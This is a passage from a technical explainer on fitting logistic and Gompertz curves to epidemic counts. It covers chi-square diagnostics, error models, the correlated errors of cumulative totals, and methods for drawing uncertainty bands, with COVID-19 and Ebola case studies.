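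The algorithm uses only information about χ² near the current parameter values, so More's *The Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm* defines the task as finding a local minimum, which may not be the lowest one. A common precaution is to try many starting points. In *Estimating the severity of COVID-19 Omicron Variant*, Rodrigues and Helene (2023) fitted the Omicron wave in six countries. For each country, they first tried a million random parameter combinations and started the fit from the one with the lowest χ².

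With growth curves, a long, nearly flat valley in chi-square is often a bigger problem than a separate false minimum. If the made-up epidemic had a final size of 20,000 instead of 10,000 and a turning point three and a half days later, its totals for the first ten days would change by less than 4 per cent. A search using only those ten days can stop almost anywhere between the two curves, depending on where it starts and how strict its stopping rule is.

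*A new logistic growth model applied to COVID-19 fatality data* (2021) reports this behaviour for a five-parameter logistic curve fitted to daily deaths. Different starting values gave widely different parameters, but the sums of squares were very similar and the fitted curves almost indistinguishable. The paper concludes that the five-parameter curve was unsuitable for forecasting from a partial wave. More data usually help. In *Effective epidemic model for COVID-19 using accumulated deaths* (2020), the fit to the later part of France's first wave was much more stable than the fit to its first weeks, and hardly depended on the starting guess.

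Sometimes a parameter drifts towards infinity along a valley in chi-square, which *Improvements to the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least-squares minimization* (2012) calls parameter evaporation. The final size, K, can do this early in an epidemic. Once K is far above the reported totals, the curve is practically exponential, and raising K further barely changes the fit. Marquardt's damping makes evaporation more likely because it is weakest for the parameters that affect the curve least. Levenberg's damping is more resistant, but Marquardt's can be much faster along a narrow valley. A fitted final size in the millions after only a few hundred cases is reason to suspect evaporation.

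### Chi-square per degree of freedom

The minimum χ² also measures how well the curve fits. If the curve is right and the assumed errors are independent, Gaussian and of the right size, χ² divided by the number of degrees of freedom (the number of counts minus the number of fitted parameters) should be about 1. A much larger value means that the curve is wrong or the assumed errors are too small. A much smaller value usually means that the assumed errors are too large, or that the curve has enough parameters to follow the noise.

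When data are few, χ² can differ from the number of degrees of freedom by a large fraction even if the model is right. *chi^2 and Linear Fits* gives the variance of χ² as twice the degrees of freedom, so a fit of 8 parameters to 58 counts should give a χ² of 50 ± 10. The hand-worked fit has 4 − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom and should give 3 ± 2.4. Its χ² of 0.98 is 0.33 per degree of freedom, and random errors alone would produce at least that much 81 per cent of the time. The fit is acceptable, but with only four totals, a slightly wrong curve would probably pass too. A χ² of at least 2 per degree of freedom would arise by chance 11 per cent of the time with 3 degrees of freedom but only about once in a thousand times with 30. Cowan and Lista therefore insist on reporting the degrees of freedom along with the ratio.

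Rodrigues and Helene used χ² in this way for Europe. They fitted Gompertz waves, plus a straight-line background for other variants, to weekly averages of daily new cases in late 2021 and early 2022. The fits for France and Germany needed two waves each, and the UK fit needed three.

| Country | χ² | Degrees of freedom | χ² per degree of freedom | Chance of a χ² at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
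| France | 9.62 | 13 | 0.74 | 72.5% |
| Germany | 2.84 | 12 | 0.24 | 99.7% |
| UK | 12.3 | 10 | 1.23 | 26.3% |

The French and British values are unremarkable. The German value is suspiciously low, because correctly sized errors would give a fit this close only about three times in a thousand. A likely reason is that the researchers estimated each week's error from the scatter of its seven daily counts. That scatter includes the regular weekend dip in reporting, which largely cancels out of a weekly average, so the assumed errors were probably too large.

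They then fitted cases and deaths in all six countries together, with 238 weekly values and 64 parameters, and obtained a χ² of 176.5 for 174 degrees of freedom. The closeness of these two numbers is weak evidence for the curves, because they had enlarged some of the errors to achieve it. They added 1 or 2 per cent of the peak height to the errors for cases in the United States, India and Brazil and for deaths in India, an addition they call arbitrary. In *A Monte Carlo approach to model COVID-19 deaths and infections* (2020), they had added a 5 per cent error for deaths in India and Russia for the same purpose. The additions in the Omicron study had little effect on the peak dates, peak heights or growth rates, so those estimates may well be sound.

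The extreme case is to set the errors entirely from the residuals, by scaling them until χ² per degree of freedom equals 1, which is possible for any curve. A straight line from zero on day 0, fitted to the four totals above with 5 per cent errors, has a χ² of 423 and gives 4,280 cases on day 40 instead of 9,500. Enlarging the errors to 59 per cent brings its χ² per degree of freedom to 1. Scaling can give a reasonable estimate of the noise if the analyst already has grounds to trust the curve, but the same residuals cannot then be used to check the curve.

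χ² per degree of freedom can also mislead when analysts use it to choose between data sets. Maltezos (2020), in *Methodology for Modelling the new COVID-19 Pandemic Spread*, studied 29 European countries and used the ratio to decide whether to fit daily cases or running totals. An earlier paper, *Parametrization Model Motivated from Physical Processes for Studying the Spread of COVID-19* (2020), preferred totals because daily reports in Greece fluctuated by about 30 per cent. But totals are smooth whether or not the curve is right, so a lower ratio for them would not make them the better choice.

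A more basic objection, from Andrae and colleagues, is that nobody can reliably count the degrees of freedom of a nonlinear model, and that the ratio "must not be used for nonlinear models at all". Their main example is a cosine wave with three parameters, which can pass through any number of points if its frequency is high enough. *Fitting and Comparing Galactic Foreground Models for Unbiased 21-cm Cosmology* (2023) repeats the warning, and *Error estimation in astronomy* (2010) applies it to errors scaled to make the ratio 1.

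A logistic curve is far less flexible than a cosine. When the counts determine all its parameters well, the model is almost linear near the minimum of χ², so the number of data points minus the number of parameters is a good approximation to the degrees of freedom. The approximation fails early in an epidemic, when χ² barely changes as some parameters vary together. An analyst can then simulate many sets of counts from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each set, and see which values of χ² occur.

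Andrae and colleagues also recommend checking that the residuals, divided by their errors, follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For an epidemic, the order of the residuals matters too. In the hand-worked fit, they alternate between positive and negative. Two positive residuals followed by two negative ones of the same sizes would give the same χ², but in a longer series such runs would suggest that the curve bends in the wrong place.

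### R² on a running total

Many papers on COVID-19 report R² instead of χ². R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared differences between the counts and their average. *Prediction and analysis of Coronavirus Disease 2019* (2020) applied R² to cumulative cases and states that the prediction is more accurate the closer R² is to 1.

A high R² is not evidence of a good fit to a running total. The total climbs from almost nothing to thousands, so the sum of squared deviations from its mean is enormous, and almost any smooth rising curve has an R² close to 1. The hand-worked fit has an R² of 0.9985, although its residuals are typically 2 or 3 per cent. A straight line through the same four totals has an R² of 0.96, even though it gives a negative number of cases on day 0 and never levels off. Batista suggests rejecting fits with an R² below 0.8, but this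 line is well above that threshold.

A higher R² does not make the projection reliable either. The Gompertz curve that projected a final size near 22 million for the made-up epidemic has an R² of 0.9988 against the totals for days 0 to 20, and the Gompertz curve that fits those days most closely would have an even higher R².

In *Using generalized logistics regression to forecast population infected by Covid-19*, Villalobos Arias (2020) obtained R² values between 0.9985 and 0.9999 for fits to six countries' totals. For Costa Rica on 1 April 2020, R² was 0.9985 and the Gompertz curve levelled off at 887 cases. The same method gave 1,310 cases on 25 March, 2,426 on 28 March and 744 on 5 April. Villalobos Arias describes a logistic fit to China's totals as not good for prediction, although its R² was 0.99955.

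Daily counts make a poor fit easier to see. In *Epidemiological theory of virus variants*, Cacciapaglia, Cot and colleagues (2021) fitted two logistic waves to daily COVID-19 cases in the UK, one for the Alpha variant and one for all the others. Cases of the other variants peaked twice, the second time in late December 2020, but a single logistic wave can have only one peak. In the running total, the second peak is only a slight change of slope. The researchers found that random error in separating the variants could not explain the second peak, yet they quote an error of under 2 per cent for the final size of the other variants' wave (1.895 ± 0.035 million).

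## Errors in the counts and the trouble with cumulative totals

Health departments rarely publish errors with their counts, so the analyst has to choose the σ in chi-square. The choice affects the fitted curve as well as its uncertainty, because each count gets a weight of 1/σ².

### Four kinds of assumed error

A constant error is the same number of cases every day, and a proportional error is a fixed percentage of the count. A Poisson error is the square root of the expected count, μ, so the variance, σ², equals μ. Counts scatter this much when cases occur independently at a known average rate. Overdispersed counts scatter more, and analysts usually describe them with the negative binomial distribution, whose variance can be a fixed multiple of μ or can grow quadratically, as μ + αμ².

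The table shows how much a count 10 per cent above the curve adds to chi-square on three days of the made-up logistic epidemic.

| Assumed error | Variance | Day 10 (119 new cases) | Day 23 (498) | Day 40 (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 20 cases | 400 | 0.35 | 6.20 | 0.12 |
| Proportional, 10% | (0.1μ)² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisson | μ | 1.19 | 4.98 | 0.68 |
| Overdispersed, linear | 5μ | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
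| Overdispersed, quadratic | μ + 0.01μ² | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

With a constant error, the fit depends mostly on the days around the peak and very little on the early rise and the tail. With a proportional error, a day with two cases counts as much as a day with 500, although chance alone can easily turn two cases into four. *The effect of policy measures, school holidays and travel*, a study of COVID-19 in Estonia, assumes proportional errors for a logistic-type curve. Poisson errors fall between these extremes. Linear overdispersion divides every Poisson contribution to chi-square by the same number, which does not change the best-fitting curve but increases its uncertainty. Quadratic overdispersion behaves like the Poisson for small counts and like a proportional error for large ones. The toolbox by Chowell and colleagues offers constant, Poisson and both kinds of overdispersed error,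 and applies them to new cases, not cumulative totals.

Poisson errors are usually too small for epidemics. On day 23 the Poisson error is 22 cases, or 4.5 per cent, but real daily counts scatter more than that because some people infect many others and reporting is uneven. Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, simulated outbreaks with a known reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. The 90 per cent intervals based on Poisson errors contained the true value 82 per cent of the time when the variance was 1.5 times the mean, and only 50 per cent when it was six times the mean. Intervals from models that allowed for the extra variance contained it close to 90 per cent of the time, even when the models assumed the wrong relation between variance and mean. For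 real counts of influenza in the US military and COVID-19 in Austria, the Poisson intervals were too narrow to see on a graph. *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* found the same with German COVID-19 data.

The amount of overdispersion has to come from the data, and it is easy to overestimate. One option in the toolbox splits the series into short bins, such as seven days, and averages the ratio of variance to mean within them. But when an epidemic is growing, the rise in cases within each bin also increases this ratio. Without any noise, new cases in the made-up epidemic climb from 119 on day 10 to 299 on day 16, and their variance over those seven days is 21 times their mean. Measuring the scatter around the fitted curve avoids this problem.

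### Reported counts as variances

An analyst who assumes Poisson errors needs the expected count, which is unknown before the fit. Many use the reported count instead, which biases the result. If the expected daily count is constant and the reported counts on three days are 80, 100 and 120, using those counts as variances gives a best fit of 97.3, because the low count has the smallest assumed error and so the greatest weight. If the variance is instead the fitted value, updated during the search, the best fit is 101.3, because raising the curve also enlarges the assumed errors, which lowers chi-square.

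The Poisson likelihood has neither bias. Maximising it is the same as minimising

2 Σ [μᵢ − yᵢ + yᵢ ln(yᵢ/μᵢ)]

where yᵢ is a reported count and μᵢ the curve's value for that day. For the three counts this gives their ordinary mean, 100. Ji, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Combined Neyman–Pearson Chi-square*, derive all three results: reported variances give the harmonic mean, fitted variances the root mean square, and the likelihood the plain mean. They also propose a compromise, one third of the first chi-square plus two thirds of the second, which gives 99.96 here.

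More data do not remove the bias. In *Comparison of χ² Variants for Poisson-Distributed Data and Ratios*, Csanád, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a constant to 400,000 simulated counts with a mean of 100. The estimate was 98.99 with reported variances, 100.50 with fitted variances, and 100.00 with the likelihood. The first estimate was about one count too low, which was 60 times its standard error. According to *Chi-square and Poissonian Data* (2008), the bias from reported variances, measured in standard errors, is roughly the number of data points divided by the square root of the total count. The made-up epidemic has 40 days of data and 9,579 new cases, so its bias is about 0.4 standard errors, which is tolerable.

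Overdispersion makes the bias larger. If the true variance is 20 times the count, using reported counts as variances pulls the curve down by roughly 20 cases a day wherever counts are well above that level. Errors proportional to the reported counts cause more bias than Poisson errors, and give an estimate of 94.7 for the three counts above. The hand-worked fit in the previous section used errors of 5 per cent of each reported total, which would make its estimate of the final size about 50 cases too low on average, a fifth of its standard error. Using reported counts as variances also fails on a day without cases, because the assumed error is zero.

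A simple remedy is to fit the curve, calculate the variances from it, hold them fixed while refitting, and repeat until the curve stops changing. Ji and colleagues describe this as a way to remove the bias. This procedure gives 100 for the three counts, since their variances are equal under a constant curve.

### Correlated errors in a running total

Suppose a health department misses 30 cases on day 5 and never finds them. The daily count is wrong only on day 5, but the running total is 30 too low from day 5 onward. To an analyst who fits the totals, the low values seem like independent evidence, although they all come from one mistake.

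If the daily errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the total after t days has variance tσ². The totals for an earlier day i and a later day j share the errors of the first i days, so their covariance is iσ² and their correlation is √(i/j). For days 9 and 10 the correlation is 0.95, but the ordinary chi-square formula treats it as zero.

Chi-square can allow for correlation if the analyst replaces the separate errors with a covariance matrix, V, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere:

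χ² = RᵀV⁻¹R

Here R is the column of residuals of the totals. Let r be the column of daily residuals, with covariance matrix W, and let A be the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Multiplying by A turns daily values into running totals, so R = Ar and V = AWAᵀ. Substituting these gives

χ² = rᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹W⁻¹A⁻¹Ar = rᵀW⁻¹r

which is chi-square on the daily counts. With two days and σ = 1, for example, the covariance matrix of the totals has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Chi-square is then 2R₁² − 2R₁R₂ + R₂², or R₁² + (R₂ − R₁)², the sum of the squared daily residuals.

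The result assumes that the total just before the first fitted day is known. Alaimo Di Loro, Divino and colleagues derive the equivalent result for likelihoods in *Nowcasting COVID‐19 incidence indicators during the Italian first outbreak* (2021). If daily counts are independent, the probability of a series of totals, given the starting total, is the product of the probabilities of the daily counts.

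Cumulative totals therefore contain no information that the daily counts lack. Their pattern looks cleaner only because the counts have been added up. *A new time-varying coefficient regression approach for analyzing infectious disease data* nevertheless uses totals because their pattern in Ontario's COVID-19 data was much cleaner, and suggests that adding up the counts may strengthen the signal.

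The effect on the quoted uncertainty can be large. Suppose the expected number of new cases is the same every day, and an analyst estimates it by fitting a straight line through the origin to ten daily running totals. If the totals had independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the daily rate would be σ/√(1² + 2² + … + 10²) = σ/√385, or 0.051σ.

The error on day 1 enters all ten totals, while the error on day 10 enters only the last. The fitted rate is the sum of each total times its day number, divided by 385. The error on day 1 therefore has a weight of (1 + 2 + … + 10)/385 = 55/385, the error on day 2 has 54/385, and so on down to 10/385 for day 10. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is 0.339, so the true standard error is 0.339σ, more than six times the calculated one. A nominal 95 per cent interval would contain the true rate only 23 per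 cent of the time. The average of the ten daily counts has a slightly smaller standard error, 0.316σ, and the usual formula gives it correctly.

Two obvious corrections still give too small a standard error. Scaling the errors until chi-square per degree of freedom equals 1 raises the calculated standard error only to about 0.056σ, because the fitted line follows most of the accumulated error and leaves small residuals. Using the correct variance for each total, tσ², but still ignoring the covariances gives a calculated standard error of 0.135σ, when the true one is 0.357σ.

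### Evidence from simulations and Ebola

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested how using running totals affects the fit of a compartmental model. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise, letting chance affect who infected whom. They then fitted a version of the model without chance to the weekly cases and to the running totals. The true basic reproduction number, R₀, was 1.4, meaning that one case would infect 1.4 people on average if everyone were susceptible.

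Both kinds of data gave roughly the right R₀ on average, since new cases and totals grow at the same rate early in an epidemic. But the nominal 99 per cent intervals from the totals contained the true value only about 25 per cent of the time. King and colleagues repeated the fits with ordinary least squares, and the intervals were still far too narrow.

They then analysed weekly Ebola reports from West Africa up to the end of September 2014. Their results for the deterministic model are below, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

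| Country | R₀ from weekly cases | R₀ from totals | Noise, k, from weekly cases | Noise, k, from totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.2 (1.2–1.3) | 1.2 (1.2–1.24) | 0.37 | 0.024 |
| Liberia | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 2.0 (1.9–2.1) | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Sierra Leone | 1.3 (1.3–1.4) | 1.3 (1.25–1.31) | 0.04 | 0.0011 |

For large counts, the proportional reporting error is the square root of k. In Guinea, this error is 61 per cent for weekly cases and 15 per cent for cumulative totals. King and colleagues treat the low noise estimates from totals as severely biased. Part of the drop is legitimate, though, because independent weekly errors partly cancel when added up. But it is a mistake to treat each new total as having an independent error of 15 per cent, because most of its error is carried over from the previous total.

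A model that included chance gave similar intervals for R₀ in Liberia, 1.7 to 2.2 from weekly cases and 1.9 to 2.1 from cumulative totals. The choice of data therefore affected the precision of R₀ more than the choice of model did. The model also matters for forecasts, because chance events in transmission add uncertainty that grows over time. For Sierra Leone, fitting a model without chance to cumulative totals gave a far narrower range of forecasts than fitting a model with chance to weekly cases.

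The researchers also compared the real weekly counts with simulations from the fitted model. In Guinea and Liberia, the real counts varied less from week to week than nearly all the simulations, a sign that the model was wrong in some way. Cumulative totals would have hidden this, and King and colleagues recommend never fitting to them. The matrix calculation above shows that cumulative totals are harmless if the analyst includes all the covariances, but then there is no reason to prefer them.

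Published Ebola studies show a similar pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 publications and found 16 estimates of R₀ for single countries that used case data and had 95 per cent intervals. The median interval was about 85 per cent narrower for the 11 models fitted to cumulative totals than for the five fitted to weekly or similar counts. The ten-day example has the same percentage difference, between 0.051 and 0.339, but this is a coincidence. The 16 estimates came from only eight publications, which also differed in their models, dates and methods, so it is unclear from the review how much of the gap was due to the totals. The review supports the simulations but would be weak evidence alone.

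Daily counts are not fully independent either. If a few extra people catch a disease early on by chance, they infect others, and cases stay above the expected curve for weeks. Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2016), in *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R_0 of Ebola*, simulated 10,000 Ebola-like outbreaks with perfect reporting, in which cases were expected to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 21 days. Among outbreaks that reached 50 cases, 95 per cent of the estimates of this growth time from the next 42 days lay between 17.0 and 30.1 days. A chi-square fit to daily counts that assumes independent errors does not account for this uncertainty.

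Their own method compares the real outbreak with simulated ones. If it uses cumulative totals, it uses them for both, so the correlation is the same on both sides and does no harm. They estimated an R₀ of 1.24 for Guinea (interval 1.04 to 1.42), while an early study they cite estimated 1.51 (interval 1.50 to 1.52).

A growth curve can allow for some of this chance variation. *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* calculates each day's expected cases by putting the previous day's reported total into the Richards formula for new cases. An early excess then raises the expected number of later cases instead of leaving a run of positive residuals.

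### When only totals are available

*Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number*, a study of the West African epidemic, warned against fitting cumulative totals by standard least squares. But *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (2015) and *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2017) both fitted totals because officials published little else. Corrections sometimes lowered those totals, so subtracting each one from the next to get new cases would have given some negative counts.

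Gaps between reports are easy to handle. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* divides the increase between successive WHO updates, which came two to nine days apart, by the number of days between them. An analyst can also fit the increase directly by comparing it with the curve's increase over the same days, C(t₂) − C(t₁).

Errors that make the cumulative total fall are harder to correct. *COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention portfolio effectiveness and risk communication predominance* assumes that the total before the fall was wrong. It discards that total, splits the change since the previous day's total equally between the two days, and goes further back if the result is still negative. This works for a misprint, but if officials have removed cases reported over several months, it puts the whole correction on the wrong days. A chi-square fit with fixed errors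 can include a negative daily count, but a fit with a Poisson or negative binomial likelihood cannot.

Some researchers still fit cumulative totals but change the weights. In *Forecasting the final disease size*, Brunner and Kühleitner (2020) fitted monthly Ebola totals with the Bertalanffy–Pütter equation, dC/dt = pCᵃ − qCᵇ, which gives the logistic curve when a = 1 and b = 2. They assumed that the variance of each total is proportional to the number of new cases in that period, so totals near the epidemic's peak get the least weight and those at the start and end get the most.

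The weighting helped somewhat. With at least 16 months of data, the best weighted curves missed the final count of 28,616 cases by 0 to 6 per cent, compared with 1 to 8 per cent for ordinary least squares. From month 21 on, the range of final sizes from all well-fitting weighted curves contained the final count, while the range from ordinary least squares contained it only at months 26 and 27. But new cases had peaked around month 10, so these were mostly projections of an epidemic near its end. With ten months of data, the weighted range had no upper limit. The researchers note that these ranges reflect the choice of curve and are not confidence intervals for errors in the data.

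Weighting does not fix the problem with cumulative totals, because it changes the variances but still assumes the covariances are zero. In the example with a constant daily rate, new cases are the same every day, so the weights are equal and the calculated standard error is still about a sixth of the true one. Brunner and Kühleitner found that the weighted residuals passed a test for normality, but they report no test for independence.

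The assumed variances are also wrong for errors that accumulate. In the made-up epidemic, Poisson errors in the daily counts would make the variance of the total nearly twice as large on day 40 as on day 23, but the proposed weighting assumes it is one-seventh as large. The weighting does suit errors caused by delay, since the number of cases still waiting to enter the total rises and falls with the number of new cases, and later reports correct the shortfall. In the Ebola data, villages also reported cases near the peak that later proved false, and nobody removed them from the earlier totals.

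Some errors affect only one cumulative total. Brunner and Kühleitner suspect that the figure for 24 June 2015, 24,472, was a misprint for 27,472. Such a misprint would make that day's count 3,000 too low and the next day's 3,000 too high. If all errors were of this kind, they would be independent in the totals but not in the daily counts. Missed and misdiagnosed cases are probably more common, but an obvious misprint needs correcting before the analyst subtracts one total from the next.

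### Errors that no random term describes

All the error models so far assume that counts are as likely to be too high as too low. But many reporting problems push the counts in one direction for days or weeks, and a larger σ does not correct that.

A new case definition can add a backlog of old cases to one day's count, as in China in February 2020. If it adds 1,000 cases on day 10, only that daily count is wrong and the analyst can leave it out, but the running total is 1,000 higher from day 10 on.

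Changes in testing are harder to detect because they can be gradual. If the share of infections that tests detect doubles over two weeks, the reported growth rate is 0.05 per day too high, and the counts may still fit a smooth curve with a good chi-square. Correcting for this requires reliable testing data. Until 19 April 2020, Italy published the number of swabs but not the number of people tested, and Alaimo Di Loro and colleagues thought the swab counts could not be used soundly for the whole first wave. They considered intensive-care occupancy the most reliable figure because the rules for testing very ill patients hardly changed. But occupancy falls as patients leave, so it cannot be fitted with a growth curve for cumulative cases.

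When analysts date cases by onset, the counts for the latest days are incomplete, and including them can badly distort the fit. Suppose that on day 20 of the made-up epidemic, 10 per cent of the cases from day 18 have not yet been reported, along with 30 per cent from day 19 and 60 per cent from day 20. The last three counts are then 338, 288 and 178 instead of 376, 412 and 444, and the epidemic seems to have peaked. A logistic curve through the totals for days 0, 10 and 20 levels off at about 6,600 cases instead of 10,000. Dating cases by report avoids this false decline but mixes recent infections with older ones. Italy, for example, counted deaths on the day they were reported, sometimes weeks after they occurred.

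Weekly cycles leave a pattern in the residuals. Alaimo Di Loro and colleagues fitted a Richards curve with negative binomial errors to Italy's daily cases. Their 95 per cent intervals contained 94.5 per cent of the counts, and the residuals looked normally distributed, but residuals seven days apart were clearly correlated. Counts were low on Mondays and Tuesdays because laboratories tested less at weekends, so they added a term for those two days. Without it, the fit treats the weekly pattern as noise. In the US military influenza data, Němcová and colleagues found that the weekly pattern made estimates depend heavily on whether the variance was linear or quadratic, and warned that the pattern can make intervals too wide.

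Many analysts remove the weekly cycle with a seven-day moving average, but this correlates the errors, as running totals do, though less strongly. Neighbouring averages share six of their seven counts, so their correlation is 0.86 if the daily errors are independent. Treating a long series of averages as independent makes the standard error of a constant rate too small by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. *The impact of mask-wearing in mitigating the spread of COVID-19* takes the seven-day average of cumulative cases, which adds this correlation to the one already in the totals. Adding up new cases in non-overlapping weeks also removes the cycle, and the errors in the weekly counts are independent if the daily errors are.

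## From data errors to a range of possible trajectories

Errors in the counts cause errors in the fitted parameters and therefore in the projection. Analysts show this uncertainty as a trajectory envelope, a band that contains a stated share of the curves compatible with the data and their assumed errors. They usually calculate the band from the fitted parameters' covariance matrix, from the parameter values that keep chi-square near its minimum, or from refits to simulated data.

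### The covariance matrix

The quickest method reuses the matrix J from the Levenberg–Marquardt search, which records how sensitive the curve is to each parameter. At the best fit, the covariance matrix of the parameters is approximately

V = (JᵀJ)⁻¹

Its diagonal holds the squared standard error of each parameter, and the other entries hold the covariances, which describe how the errors in two parameters move together. To carry these errors forward to day t, the analyst works out g, the change in the curve's value on that day per unit change in each parameter. The variance of the projected value is then gᵀVg. For two parameters this is

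g₁²V₁₁ + g₂²V₂₂ + 2g₁g₂V₁₂

Repeating the calculation for each day and drawing lines 1.96 standard errors above and below the best curve gives a 95 per cent band. The method is called linear propagation because it treats the projected value as a linear function of the parameters.

For a straight line this is exact. Suppose an outbreak grows exponentially and each of ten daily counts has an independent error of 10 per cent. The natural logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, a + bt, and an error of 10 per cent in a count is an error of about 0.1 in its logarithm. For n counts with error σ, the standard error of the fitted line on day t is

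s(t) = σ√[1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where t̄ is the middle of the fitting window. For days 1 to 10, t̄ is 5.5 and the sum is 82.5. Fourteen days past the last count is day 24, which is 18.5 days from the middle, so the standard error is 0.1 × √(0.1 + 342.25/82.5) = 0.206.

| Days past the last count | Standard error, ten counts | Standard error, twenty counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.046 |
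| 7 | 0.131 | 0.068 |
| 14 | 0.206 | 0.094 |
| 28 | 0.359 | 0.147 |

Because these are errors in the logarithm, they become multiplicative factors in the projection. With ten counts, the 95 per cent band at 14 days runs from two thirds of the best estimate to one and a half times it. At 28 days it runs from half to double. With twenty counts, the band at 14 days narrows to about 20 per cent either way, mostly because the error in the slope falls from 0.0110 to 0.0039 per day when the line is fitted to twice as many counts over twice as long. The narrower band is valid only if growth stayed exponential for all twenty days.

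### Varying one parameter at a time

In the ten-count example, the standard errors are 0.068 for the intercept a and 0.011 for the slope b, and the two estimates have a correlation of −0.89. The correlation is negative because a line that starts too low has to climb too steeply to pass through the same counts. An analyst who varies each parameter separately ignores this correlation and can get a range of trajectories that is too wide or too narrow.

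One version of the mistake is to hold the slope at its best value and move the intercept until chi-square has risen by 1, then do the reverse. This gives errors of 0.032 in the intercept and 0.0051 in the slope. Cowan and Lista give the general rule that, for two parameters with correlation ρ, fixing one multiplies the error in the other by √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.46 here. Combining the two reduced errors for day 24 gives an error of 0.126 instead of the correct 0.206.

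Another version uses the full errors but omits the covariance term, which gives 0.273. If the analyst numbers the days from the last count instead of from the start, the correlation becomes positive and the same omission gives 0.165. Renumbering the days changes neither the line nor the data, so a correct calculation must give the same result either way.

Some analysts draw an "upper" curve by setting every parameter to the top of its range. Raising both the intercept and the slope by one standard error increases chi-square by 17.6, so the data practically rule out the resulting line.

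Correlation also explains how a projection can be more certain than the parameters behind it. Roosa and Chowell (2019), in *Assessing parameter identifiability in compartmental dynamic models using a computational approach*, refitted models of influenza, Ebola and Zika to simulated data. Individual parameters tended to become more uncertain as the researchers estimated more of them together, but the basic reproduction number, which combines several parameters, often stayed well determined. A growth curve can likewise project next week's cases fairly well while the epidemic's final size is still very uncertain.

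### A chosen rise in chi-square

The second method keeps every set of parameters whose chi-square is within a chosen amount of the minimum. The analyst searches a grid of values, or draws them at random, and plots the curve for each set kept. The highest and lowest values on each day form the envelope. To find the range of a single parameter, such as the final size K, the analyst fixes K, minimizes chi-square over the other parameters, and repeats this for other values of K until chi-square has risen by the chosen amount.

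The amount depends on how many quantities the range has to contain at once.

| Quantities contained together | Rise for 68% | Rise for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3.84 |
| Two | 2.30 | 5.99 |
| Three | 3.53 | 7.81 |

A rise of 1 in chi-square gives the standard error of each parameter, however many the curve has, as Cowan and Lista explain, while a region meant to contain all of them together needs a larger rise. This makes it easy to pick the wrong row. The projected count on a particular day is a single quantity, so a rise of 1 is right for it. In the log-line example, this gives a standard error of 0.206 at 14 days, the same as the covariance matrix gave.

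A rise of 2.30 in chi-square gives 0.313 instead. The wider band contains the true line on every day, past and future, 68 per cent of the time. The narrower band does so only 39 per cent of the time, because a line can be inside it on day 24 and outside it on day 5. For a curve with three parameters, a region with a rise of 1 contains all three true values only 20 per cent of the time. Both bands are legitimate, but a graph labelled "68 per cent" should make clear which one it shows.

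### Refitting simulated data

The third method, the parametric bootstrap, replaces formulas with repetition. The analyst

1. fits the curve to the real counts;
2. simulates a new set of counts by adding random errors of the assumed size to the fitted curve;
3. refits the curve to the simulated counts, by the same procedure as before;
4. extends the refitted curve to the horizon;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and takes percentiles of the results.

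In their tutorial, Chowell and colleagues use 300 simulated data sets and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of a 95 per cent interval. Cowan and Lista give a formula for the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from n simulations, about 1/√(2n), which is 4 per cent for 300. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are less precise, because only seven or eight of the 300 curves lie beyond each.

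The bootstrap has a practical advantage when the fit ignores some property of the errors, such as the correlation between running totals. If the bootstrap adds noise to the daily counts, sums them and refits the totals, it gives the right spread even though each fit still ignores the correlation. Adding independent noise to each total gives the wrong spread because the simulated totals then lack the correlation.

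The size of the simulated errors matters more than the number of simulations. For their forecasts of Spain's COVID-19 waves, López and colleagues assumed Poisson errors, refitted the curve to each simulated series, and extended each refitted curve into the future. On the worst day of the first wave, 20 March 2020, Spain reported 10,651 cases. The Poisson error on that count is 103, or 1 per cent, far less than the usual scatter in daily reports. Errors this small can't produce a wide range of trajectories, even over the 60-day forecast horizon. The researchers warn that forecasts become less reliable further into the future.

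### When the methods disagree

For a straight line with Gaussian errors, all three methods give the same answer, apart from random variation in the bootstrap. For a curve that levels off, their answers can differ widely if the data end before the turning point.

Suppose the totals for days 0, 10 and 20 of the made-up logistic epidemic each have an independent error of 5 per cent, which is simpler than the errors in real totals. Linear propagation gives a final size of 10,000 ± 3,440, whereas the rise in chi-square gives an asymmetric range.

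| Method | 68% range for K | 95% range for K |
|---|---|---|
| Linear propagation | 6,560 to 13,440 | 3,260 to 16,740 |
| Rise in chi-square | 7,500 to 15,800 | 6,200 to 45,000 |

The lower end of the linear 95 per cent range is impossible, or nearly so, because 3,555 cases had already been reported by day 20. The upper end is much too low, because raising K barely worsens the fit. Lowering K soon worsens it, since the curve would have to flatten before day 20. An exponential curve, which has no final size, raises chi-square by only 5.9. A 99 per cent range, which allows a rise of 6.63, therefore has no upper limit.

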